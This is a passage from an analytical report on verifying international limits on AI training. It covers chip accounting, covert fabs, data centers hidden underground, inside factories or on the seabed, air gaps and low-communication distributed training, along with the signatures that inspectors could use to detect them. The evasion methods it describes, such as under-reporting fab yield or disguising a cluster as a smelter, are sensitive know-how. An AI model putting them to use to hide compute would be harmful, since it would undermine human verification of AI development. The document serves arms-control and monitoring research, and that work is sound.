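√(0.6² + 0.8² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.0

The gap of half a million is smaller than the margin of error, so it does not prove cheating and could be due entirely to bad paperwork. Even if the records balanced perfectly, a million H100e could still be missing, because the count of 100 million is accurate only to within 1%. Running for 100 days at the 40% utilization assumed earlier, a million H100e would perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 3.5 times the limit in the loosest proposed ban.

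The square-root rule also underestimates how many chips a state could hide. It assumes that errors are accidental, and so as likely to make the gap too large as too small. A cheating state can push every error the same way by hiding some production, exaggerating its scrap and arranging for inspectors to count some chips twice. In the example, it could then hide as many as 1.5 million chips.

Better records would shrink these errors, but not enough to enforce the strictest proposals. The 290 H100s that could break the MIRI draft's ban on new training within 100 days are about three millionths of a stock of 100 million. Counting is more useful for estimating the maximum size of a hidden project. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, treat the roughly one million chips that tracing would leave unexplained as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

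### Lessons from nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors have had the same problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares the amount of uranium and plutonium a facility should have with the amount it measures there, and calls the difference "material unaccounted for". Some difference is normal, because material sticks to pipes and no instrument is perfect. A large reprocessing plant can separate about eight tonnes of plutonium from spent fuel in a year. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kilograms a year, ten times the 8 kilograms the agency treats as roughly enough for one bomb.

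The IAEA therefore uses cameras and seals as well as measurement. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors check the seals during visits to detect undeclared movement of nuclear material. Similar seals on storage rooms or server cabinets would let inspectors count the chips once and then check that nobody has opened the door.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each one can have a unique identifier. An inspector who finds 9,999 chips where the register lists 10,000 can tell which one is missing. Errors in the count come mostly from gaps in old records, so an agreement could count new chips far more accurately than chips sold before it began. But stored chips are easier to hide, because plutonium is dangerous to handle and gives off radiation that instruments can detect.

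South Africa is the best-known case in which inspectors reconstructed a secret program after it had ended. The country built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 without revealing them. IAEA inspectors began checking its declared uranium later that year. After President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the weapons program in March 1993, the inspectors went back through the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have made. They concluded that the amount was consistent with what South Africa had declared.

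The government had destroyed many of the documents about the weapons, but the enrichment plant's records survived. The inspectors could also check those records against the large quantity of depleted uranium that enrichment leaves behind. Its amount and composition give some indication of how much enriched uranium a plant has produced. Chip production leaves comparable traces in records of silicon wafers, memory purchases and factory output.

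South Africa, however, wanted the inspectors to succeed. It had given up its weapons and had little to gain from withholding material, so it opened its sites and made its staff available. A state with a hidden project would have strong reasons to falsify its records or deliberately lose them.

The case also shows a limit of accounting. For more than a year, inspectors checked uranium from dismantled bombs that South Africa had not told them about. A state could likewise train a model before an agreement bans it, keep a copy, and then declare every chip it owns. The chip count would be correct, but inspectors would not know about the model.

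### An estimate of the largest hidden stock

The most specific forecast of how much a state could hide comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's data centers. The group recommends this plan but does not predict that it will happen.

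According to a supplement on covert projects, if China began a competent diversion effort a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity by the start of the deal "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". A reader quoted this estimate in the discussion of suggestions for further work on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. The range is an 80% interval, so the group thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside it. The same reader gave the median as 1.5 million H100e.

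These figures fit the scenario's assumption that the world will have about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. The interval is then 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, and the median is 1.5 million, or 0.75% of the total. In one branch of the scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100e, in the lower part of the range.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by someone who contributed some writing to the scenario, reports that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 200 million would be 3 million H100e, twice the median of 1.5 million. The simplest explanation for the difference is that 1.5% is a cautious figure near the top of the interval, and that its resemblance to the median is a coincidence. Rodriguez and Cox, who also summarize the plan, write that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that governments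 could declare, which leaves about 2 million H100e elsewhere.

The supplement's estimate is a share of the world's AI computing capacity, but the Astral Codex Ten summary also applies the 98.5% to China's own chips, which gives a much smaller hidden stock. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had roughly a tenth of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. If it still had a tenth in 2029, it would own about 20 million H100e, and 1.5% of that would be 300,000. A hidden stock of 1.5 million would be 7.5% of China's total. The larger figures are the ones to use because they follow the supplement.

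The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently, and that China is also competent but has only one year to prepare. According to Astral Codex Ten, most chips are in enormous data centers that are hard to hide, and investigators can trace the others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. More preparation time or less help from those companies would presumably raise the estimate.

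Public tracing today leaves a much larger share of chips unexplained than the AI Futures Project's median estimate of below 1%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a million chips to remain unexplained, about 5% of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count. Closing this gap is plausible because governments can demand records that Epoch cannot see and a growing share of chips goes to a few giant buyers, but it depends on investigative work that nobody has done.

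Because the threshold is "unambiguous evidence", the United States might strongly suspect a much smaller diversion without being able to prove it. A co-author of the scenario told the reader that the 1.5 million figure does not account for detection, so it describes what China might have at the outset, not what it could keep hidden for years. AI Futures Project says that many members of its team had different intuitions about covert projects and that considerable uncertainty remains. The interval is best read as an informed guess about a well-run agreement.

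### Making chips in secret

A state that makes its own chips has no foreign seller whose records could expose it. But it needs a fab, a factory that prints circuits onto silicon wafers. The most advanced fabs print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of very fast memory placed beside the processor. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, three firms produce it, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the processor to the memory.

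Because so few companies supply these parts, Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, and they expect the same for the next few years. China probably has the best chance of proving them wrong, since it is already building a chip industry that can do without many foreign suppliers.

Huawei will ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, an article on the Taiwanese news site UDN. Half are meant to be Ascend 950s. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) explains that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes these without EUV lithography machines. Instead, Chinese fabs use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. UDN reports that Nvidia's best chip has about four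 times the computing power of Huawei's best, and that analysts expect China to need at least ten years to match current EUV machines.

Memory is another bottleneck. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume, and that US rules bar the three foreign suppliers from selling it to China. CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, has reportedly begun trial production of one type of HBM. These limits matter because a state needs good chips in large numbers, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues.

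A secret fab would have to compete for the same machines, memory and engineers as China's known fabs, which cannot meet demand. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that a shortage of manufacturing capacity would be the main constraint on Chinese AI chips through 2028. Diverting equipment to a secret site would worsen that shortage, and the companies waiting for chips might notice.

A fab is also much harder to hide than a warehouse. Stored chips need no electricity or cooling and only a few guards. A fab needs filtered air, very pure water, replacement parts, a large skilled staff and steady deliveries of gases and chemicals for as long as it operates. Simpler chips would require a simpler fab, and better algorithms might eventually make such chips sufficient for a forbidden project. But Koopmanschap and Barten argue that even this fab would be larger and easier to find than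 the data center that used its chips.

A fab's owner is easier to conceal than the fab itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated fabs whose ownership remains unclear. Outsiders know the fabs exist but would not know whose declaration should include their output.

For this reason, a state would probably do better to hide part of a known fab's output than to build a secret one. Inspectors could estimate that output with a simple product:

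working chips = wafers × chips per wafer × yield

A state could hide chips by under-reporting its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a fab processes 20,000 wafers with 60 chips on each and a true yield of 45%, which gives 540,000 working chips. If the state reports a yield of 40%, it declares 480,000 chips and keeps 60,000, and its wafer count is still correct. This lie would be more believable from China because SMIC gets substantially fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC does, according to Tom's Hardware.

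Inspectors could respond by watching the chips being tested, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that fabs could be monitored continuously. Inspectors could also count high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because a chip that secretly passed its tests still needs memory before it can train a large model. For this they would need to know where the memory comes from, and Huawei does not say who makes the HBM it designs. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* proposes another check, in which states declare their chipmaking machines as well as their chips.

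Small percentage errors in the count will matter more if China's chip industry grows as planned. UDN reports that Chinese manufacturers want to raise their output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month in 2025 to more than 500,000 by 2030. One percent of the larger figure is 5,000 wafers a month, or a sixth of their monthly output in 2025. Not all of those wafers will be for AI chips, but a 1 percent error in 2030 could hide as many wafers as a substantial fab makes today.

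### How a hidden stock ages

Hidden chips wear out, and their owner cannot openly buy replacements. If a fixed fraction of them fails each year:

chips left = starting stock × (1 − annual failure rate)^years

A stock of one million chips would fall to about 770,000 after five years at a 5% annual failure rate, or about 440,000 at 15%. These rates are illustrative, and heavy use in a poorly cooled building could raise them. The state could slow the decline by keeping some chips switched off as spares and reusing parts from broken servers.

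A hidden stock also loses value as its chips become obsolete, but it can stay useful for years. According to IFP, earlier generations of AI chips remained in use for training frontier models for roughly four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, even though the newer Blackwell chips were already on sale.

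Old chips also become relatively expensive to run. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' computing power per watt rises about 1.6-fold each year. After four years, a hidden stock would therefore need about 6.6 times as much electricity as new chips to do the same work. More efficient chips make small data centers harder to detect, but a project that cannot obtain them doesn't benefit.

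A hidden stock of chips loses importance faster under an agreement that lets lawful computing capacity keep growing, as Plan A does. If that capacity doubled each year from 200 million H100e, a hidden stock of 1.5 million would fall from 0.75% of the total to about 0.05% in four years, even if no chip failed. Under an agreement that halts chip production, lawful chips age too, and the hidden stock could keep roughly the same share.

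Better algorithms can more than offset the loss of chips. If they kept cutting the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a stockpile that lost 10% of its chips annually would still become about 2.7 times as useful each year, provided the hidden project could learn or invent the new methods. The project may fall further behind its lawful rivals as its chips age, but still get closer to a capability that the agreement was meant to prevent.

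## Underground, disguised and underwater data centers

Stored chips are fairly easy to hide. Training with them requires an industrial plant that runs day and night for months, which the state must also hide. How hard that is depends largely on the plant's size. The example here is a single site with 100,000 H100e, the same size as the cluster in the earlier examples.

### Power and heat

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) estimate in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that such a site would draw about 150 megawatts. The chips alone take about 70 megawatts, and the rest of the servers and the network switches take the remainder. A cluster with denser hardware could plausibly draw up to 200 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb implies 100 megawatts, but that figure is rougher because it relies on the data sheet of one Nvidia server. Over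 a year, a site drawing 150 megawatts would use 1.3 terawatt-hours, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a large AI data center typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt, including chips. An ordinary site of 150 to 200 megawatts would cost $4.5 billion to $6 billion, and any tunneling or disguise would add to that.

In one branch of the Plan A scenario, the hidden project has 500,000 H100e. If those were all H100s, they would draw 750 to 1,000 megawatts, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Newer chips need much less power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a Nebraska site with an estimated 199,000 H100e, whose computing equipment draws 237 megawatts. Epoch projects that the site will have 904,000 H100e on 395 megawatts by late 2028. The table applies these ratios to the two hidden sites.

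| Chips in use | Power for 100,000 H100e | Power for 500,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H100s or similar (Teague and colleagues) | 150–200 MW | 750–1,000 MW |
| Google Omaha's mix in 2026 | 119 MW | 595 MW |
| Google Omaha's projected mix in late 2028 | 44 MW | 218 MW |

The Omaha rows exclude cooling and other losses, for which Epoch usually adds 20% to 40%. The drop from 2026 to 2028 is about 1.65-fold a year. A state that could obtain the 2028 chips could run 500,000 H100e on little more power than 100,000 H100s need, but a state using chips hoarded years earlier could not.

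The heat from all this electricity has to leave the site. A state can move or dilute the heat but can't eliminate it. The same is true of several other signatures, as the next table shows.

| Signature | How monitors could detect it | What concealment can remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Grid records; satellite images of power lines and substations | A private power plant takes the load off the grid, or a factory explains it | Fuel supplies and exhaust, or a factory that uses too much power for its output |
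| Waste heat | Thermal cameras on satellites or drones | Water carries the heat away from the building | The same amount of heat at a vent or an outfall |
| Excavation and construction | Optical and radar satellites; seismic sensors | A mine or an existing building covers most of the work | Excavated rock, truck traffic or ships |
| Cooling plant, transformers and generators | High-resolution optical satellites | Burial or a roof hides the equipment | Openings for air or water, and the suppliers' order books |
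| Deliveries and repairs | Satellites, customs data and ship tracking | Ordinary factory traffic provides cover | Orders for unusual parts |

Manufacturers' order books could help reveal hidden data centers because few companies make the largest transformers. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a report that predicts mysteriously longer waits for generators and transformers from China, and treats them as a sign that China is diverting equipment to its own sites. Longer waits would be weak evidence on their own, since the worldwide boom in data-center construction could also cause them.

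### Measuring a known site

Analysts can learn a lot about a large data center from satellites once they know where it is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests this on two sites, using ordinary daylight images.

One is a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, which is not much smaller than the hidden site in the example. In April 2025 its developer, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that the builders had not finished the foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Images taken during construction can also reveal the planned rows of server racks before a roof covers them.

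The other is Colossus, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's company xAI. The local utility had published that one large substation there could supply about 150 megawatts. A third substation looked about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it could supply another 150 megawatts, which the utility's later statements broadly confirmed. Photographs from a hired plane showed 35 gas turbines at the site in spring 2025, although xAI had permits for only 15. The same search for turbines could expose a hidden site that generates its own electricity.

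Epoch goes further and estimates power use from cooling equipment. Its analysts count the cooling units and use the number and size of their fans to work out how much heat each can remove:

computing power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. At one Omaha building, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The method fails badly when analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size.

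Power is a poor guide to computing capacity, though. A site drawing 119 megawatts could have 100,000 H100e with Omaha's current mix of chips, or about 270,000 with the projected one. Epoch narrows the range by looking at which chips the owner has bought, but nobody would have that information for a hidden site.

Thermal images can help show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50-megawatt building that reportedly started up in October 2025. The company reviewed thermal images from a drone survey the following March and concluded that the building was not operating. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so its account is not independent, but the basic method is sound. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors look for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day, because the chips inside run continuously.

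### Finding an unknown site

Epoch usually learns about data centers from news reports, company announcements and other databases before it turns to satellite images. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and recognized buildings like those at another Amazon site. They knew where to search and what the buildings might look like, and a state running a hidden project would try to conceal both.

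Public coverage of data centers is improving quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch's map covered 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025. By December 2026, Epoch put its coverage at 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. But nearly all the sites it has added belong to companies that were not trying to hide them, and Epoch says it will miss obscure sites and many below 100 megawatts.

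Analysts tell an AI data center from a warehouse or factory by a combination of three features: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. Cooling is the most useful because, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out, massive chillers are hard to hide. But Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects that design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

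According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data center's size strongly affects how easily it can be disguised. Cooling towers are economical only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, and in the United States just 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one. A 2,000-square-meter building with a row of large cooling towers is therefore suspicious. A one-megawatt data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, which gives a state one reason to split a project into many small sites.

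Joshua Clymer's experiment with an automated classifier fits this pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. But these were ordinary data centers, so the perfect score on the large ones is little evidence that the classifier would recognize a disguised site.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Analysts could eliminate many of them by checking permits and grid records, but a state hiding a site could falsify both, or build decoys to waste inspectors' time.

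The Federation of American Scientists similarly considers satellite images better for following construction than for watching a finished site, and doubts that analysts could reliably find even very large data centers without knowing their locations, because the buildings may look too generic. The Ajman images from May 2024, for example, already showed fenced construction yards and storage units five months before the developer announced the project, but anyone who didn't know the plans would have seen an ordinary building site.

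Construction is still the best time to catch a hidden project. A typical data center takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so satellites have many chances to photograph it. The state can avoid this risk by finishing the site before monitoring begins. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images less robust than their six main layers of verification, so they count them as a supplement.

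### Underground sites

Analysts cannot photograph the halls, generators and chillers of a data center that is entirely underground. Such data centers already exist, including one in a Stockholm bunker, although Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, describes them as an expensive niche. Miller also reports that drone strikes on several Amazon data centers have revived interest in protected sites, so a government could say it was building underground to protect against attack.

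Digging is hard to hide. At Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 2,000 square meters for 10,000 H100e, the example site would need 20,000 square meters. If the rooms were 6 meters high, workers would have to remove 120,000 cubic meters of rock, not counting tunnels or space for cooling. Rock expands by perhaps half when broken, so this would fill about 9,000 trucks at 20 cubic meters each. Optical satellites could detect the trucks and the growing heap of rock, while radar satellites can measure small movements of the ground above new tunnels. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use geophysical methods to look for underground construction.

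A state could avoid most of this work by using an old mine, and an active mine would give it a plausible reason for the truck traffic. Teague and colleagues suggest that a state might disguise the construction as mining or civil engineering and generate its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that concealment can also suppress the signals that geophysical methods rely on. They do not estimate how large a site would have to be for those methods to detect it.

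Removing the heat is probably the harder problem once the site is running. Rock conducts heat so slowly that the walls of a cavern this size would absorb less than 1% of the heat from a 100-day run. Air or water would have to carry out the rest. Water cooling would take about 3.6 cubic meters per second if the water warmed by 10°C, which would require large pipes, pumps and an outfall. Air cooling would require large vents that a thermal camera might detect on a cold night.

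An underground data center also needs power, and a grid connection requires a substation and leaves records with the utility. A private gas plant avoids those records but produces more heat. At 40% efficiency, it would burn 375 megawatts of fuel to generate 150 megawatts of electricity and release the other 225 as heat on site. Burial therefore hides a site's purpose better than its existence. Analysts might notice that an underground installation uses a lot of power without being able to tell what is inside. Burial alone did not keep Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow secret.

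### Sites inside factories

A state could instead put the chips in a factory that already uses a great deal of electricity, such as an aluminum smelter or a steelworks. The site would already have power lines and would need little new construction. Teague and colleagues consider this easier than building underground or underwater, because the equipment could arrive in ordinary shipments and nobody would be surprised to see workers coming and going.

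Grid records would be of limited use in finding such a site. Data centers draw nearly the same amount of power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, including some sites of up to 500 megawatts. Even with complete records, an inspector would therefore find many steady loads as large as the hidden site's, most of them legitimate.

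Heat is also less revealing when a data center is disguised as a factory. Many factories have cooling towers, and those that run around the clock stay warm all night. A detailed thermal image might distinguish furnaces from server halls, since furnaces release much of their heat at high temperatures and chips release it at low ones. It is unknown how well this would work against a careful disguise. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imaging of data centers as a subject for future research and points to HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can distinguish details 3.5 meters across.

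Comparing the factory's electricity use with its output is a more promising approach. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 megawatt-hours, so 150 megawatts would produce around 94,000 tonnes a year. If chips use that power instead, the smelter will produce less metal and consume less ore. Inspectors could look for the shortfall in rail, port and sales records. If the smelter keeps up its production, the state has to bring in another 150 megawatts for the chips, and the new transformers and power lines may be visible.

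These comparisons require good data on many factories, and a government can falsify the production figures. But server halls look nothing like a smelter, so a single visit to the right building could expose the project. Inspectors would need enough evidence to choose that building, and the right to enter a site that the state has not declared as a data center.

### Underwater sites

Teague and colleagues investigated whether a state could train a large model on the seabed with 100,000 H100e, and whether anyone would notice. The seabed may seem an ideal place to hide a data center because it is out of sight and the water is cold.

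Underwater data centers are sealed capsules connected to the shore by a cable. Some designs contain dry nitrogen at atmospheric pressure and pass seawater through heat exchangers. Others are filled with a non-conductive fluid that cools the servers directly and helps the walls withstand the outside pressure.

Microsoft tested the nitrogen design in Project Natick, which ran from 2015 until the company formally ended it in 2024. Its largest capsule, with 864 servers and a 240-kilowatt power supply, spent two years on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland. The Chinese company Highlander runs the only commercial underwater data centers. Its site off Hainan has two capsules with about 400 servers each. A newer site near Shanghai, which is only partly underwater, was using 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

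A hidden site would need 150 to 200 megawatts, at least 600 times the capacity of the Orkney capsule. Teague and colleagues estimate that this would take 75 to 100 capsules, assuming 2 megawatts per capsule, which is more than anyone has verifiably achieved underwater. The capsules would cover between 1.7 and 9 hectares if spaced 15 to 30 meters apart.

Power and cooling probably wouldn't prevent a state from running a large data center underwater. Submarine cables already carry gigawatts, and seawater is an excellent coolant. In an early test of Microsoft's Project Natick, cooling took only 3% of the power. Networking is harder, because a large cluster needs hundreds of switches and a dense web of short cables, but a determined state could probably build the network.

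The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, or more than 4,700 over a 100-day run. Software can often restart the work on spare machines, but someone still has to replace the broken parts. Technicians also often have to reconnect network parts by unplugging and replugging them, or clean dust from optical fibers, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule on the seabed.

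This is harder than Natick's results suggest. Fewer than 1% of its servers failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, and Microsoft credited the nitrogen atmosphere and the absence of people bumping the equipment. However, the Orkney capsule contained no GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. Nitrogen would also not prevent the optical link failures that disrupt large clusters. A state could install many spare chips and connections instead of repairing failed ones, but Teague and colleagues expect this to cause severe delays. It could also raise capsules for repair. One company claims that this takes 4 to 16 hours, but nobody has independently demonstrated it at scale.

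### Detecting a site on the seabed

Heat from an underwater site would be surprisingly difficult to detect. The temperature rise depends on how much water flows past:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

Sea temperatures naturally vary by about 0.3 to 0.5°C, which would hide a smaller rise. Teague and colleagues consider a case that favors detection, in which 200 megawatts of heat enters the water across a site only 100 meters wide and mixes through only the top 10 meters. The rise stays below 0.3°C if the current is faster than about 0.17 meters per second, and they say most coastal currents are well above that. In a lake or sheltered bay, the water might move at only 0.005 meters per second. There, even 150 megawatts spread over a wider site and mixed to a depth of 35 meters would warm the water by about 0.7°C, and by 2.4°C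 in summer, when only the top layer mixes.

Better cameras would not solve this problem. HotSat-2 produces much sharper images than older thermal satellites, but it works in a different part of the infrared spectrum from the sensors that measure sea temperature accurately. Satellites have tracked warm water for 100 kilometers from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 megawatts and releases the water at the surface.

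Sound is somewhat more useful. Transformers hum at twice the frequency of the electricity supply, 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating sensor could probably pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometers away. A state controls the sea up to 22 kilometers from its coast, so monitors would usually have to place the sensor in the state's waters, secretly or with permission. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a single offshore wind turbine is louder than the whole underwater cluster. A small robotic submarine with sonar could identify the capsules, but an alert navy might hear it approaching.

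The state is most exposed while it is building the site. Its shipyards would have to make dozens of pressure-resistant capsules, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar skills. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables the site would need. Commercial ships normally broadcast their positions. Analysts can find ships that have switched off their transmitters by comparing those broadcasts with radar images, which can be taken at night and through clouds.

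Monitors would miss this evidence if the state laid the cable before an agreement began or made the work look commercial. Highlander wants to have 100 capsules at Hainan eventually, about as many as the hidden site would need, so ships carrying capsules there would not look suspicious. But inspectors could ask to examine a declared commercial site, and repair ships would keep returning to a hidden one.

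Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is possible but much less likely than an underground one or one disguised as a factory. They expect an underwater site to be harder to detect once it is running, but judge that the difficulty of hiding construction at sea outweighs this advantage. Their ranking is an informed judgment rather than a measurement, since they did not study the two land-based options in the same detail. Maintenance needs strongly support the ranking, because a technician can walk into a mine or a factory but not into a submerged capsule. This argument would be weaker if engineers developed robots that could do repairs inside the capsules.

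Koopmanschap and Barten, discussing hidden sites in general, consider it difficult to hide 100,000 H100e, but say that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e with full confidence. They also say that researchers have not studied deliberate concealment enough.

### What an air gap hides

A state could also disconnect the site from every outside network (an air gap). Foreign hackers could no longer reach its computers over the internet, and intelligence agencies could not intercept training data or progress reports entering or leaving the site.

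An air gap would hinder a training project less than one might expect. If the whole cluster is on one site, the heavy traffic between chips never leaves it. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, takes up about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. A courier could carry that on a few large hard drives, and could also carry a finished model with a trillion parameters, which takes up only about 2 terabytes.

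The closest published design, in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), is meant to protect AI models from theft by foreign states. It divides the system into separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction, rather than using a complete air gap. The design is supposed to meet Security Level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines as protection that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers.

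RAND says that organizations could build these data centers today with proven technology, but only with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Those limits are better suited to running a finished model than to training a new one. Researchers change their code constantly during training, and technicians need physical access to a cluster that is interrupted dozens of times a day. A hidden training site would probably have to relax some of RAND's rules, which would give spies more opportunities.

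An air gap does not hide a data center's power supply, heat, construction or deliveries. A large data center with no internet traffic might attract attention, although low traffic at a site that passes for a smelter would not. An air gap would also prevent any chips that are supposed to report their location from doing so.

An air gap does not keep out every cyberattack. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection. It probably got in on a removable drive. A hidden AI project would also need to bring in drives, to load its training data and software.

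## Training spread across many small sites

Small data centers are easier to disguise than large ones, so a state could divide a hidden project among dozens or even thousands of rooms. Whether this works depends mostly on how much data the rooms must exchange during training. Ordinary training methods exchange far too much data for slow links, but newer methods exchange hundreds of times less, and researchers have already used them to train fairly large models over the internet.

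### Why chips normally sit close together

In each step of training, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it predicts the text better. If several groups of chips split the batch, each group calculates a slightly different adjustment, and they must average their results before the next step. The adjustment has one number for every parameter, so it is about as large as the model.

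For a model with 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each:

100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes = 1,600 gigabits

If the sites exchange 200 gigabytes of data at every training step, each exchange takes 16 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second. Suppose the run needs 100 days of computing and 235,000 steps, the number that Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Each step then takes about 37 seconds of computing, and waiting for the exchanges would lengthen the run by more than 40%. At 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection, each exchange would take 4.4 hours, and all of them together would take about 120 years.

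The traffic falls if the groups exchange updates less often:

average traffic = size of update ÷ (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

Exchanging data at every step requires an average of about 43 gigabits per second. Exchanging it once every 500 steps lowers that to about 87 megabits per second, which the home connection could barely carry.

### How low-communication training works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that language models can still learn well with such rare exchanges. DiLoCo stands for "distributed low-communication" training, and most later methods build on it. It works as follows:

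1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, usually 500 in the original experiments.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved and sends that difference to the others or to a coordinator.
4. The coordinator averages the differences.
5. An "outer update" moves the shared model in the average direction, with some momentum from earlier rounds, and every site starts again from the result.

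The copies drift apart while the sites train separately, and averaging them can lose some of the progress. In the 2023 experiments, this effect was small. Eight groups of chips that exchanged updates every 500 steps reached a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same data and computing. Exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made perplexity only 2.9% worse. But the largest model had 400 million parameters, 1/250 as many as in the example above.

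DiLoCo reduces average traffic but not the peak, because every site sends its whole update at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads the load by sending different parts of the model at different times while training continues. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version that also lets sites run at different speeds. A central computer combines updates from only the sites that are ready. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, 16 independent groups kept 86% of the system's capacity doing useful work, compared with 40% for a single group. Because training can continue without every site, a hidden project could keep going after inspectors closed one.

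### The largest runs so far

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published run of this kind. Participants contributed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips each, joined and left as they liked, and communicated over ordinary internet connections. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens.

The participants exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps. From each block of 4,096 numbers, they sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This averaged about 0.2 bits per parameter, so an update for the whole model was about 2 gigabytes. Each participant saved what it had not sent and added most of it to the next update. With the same compression, an update for the 100-billion-parameter model in the example would take less than four minutes to upload at 100 megabits per second.

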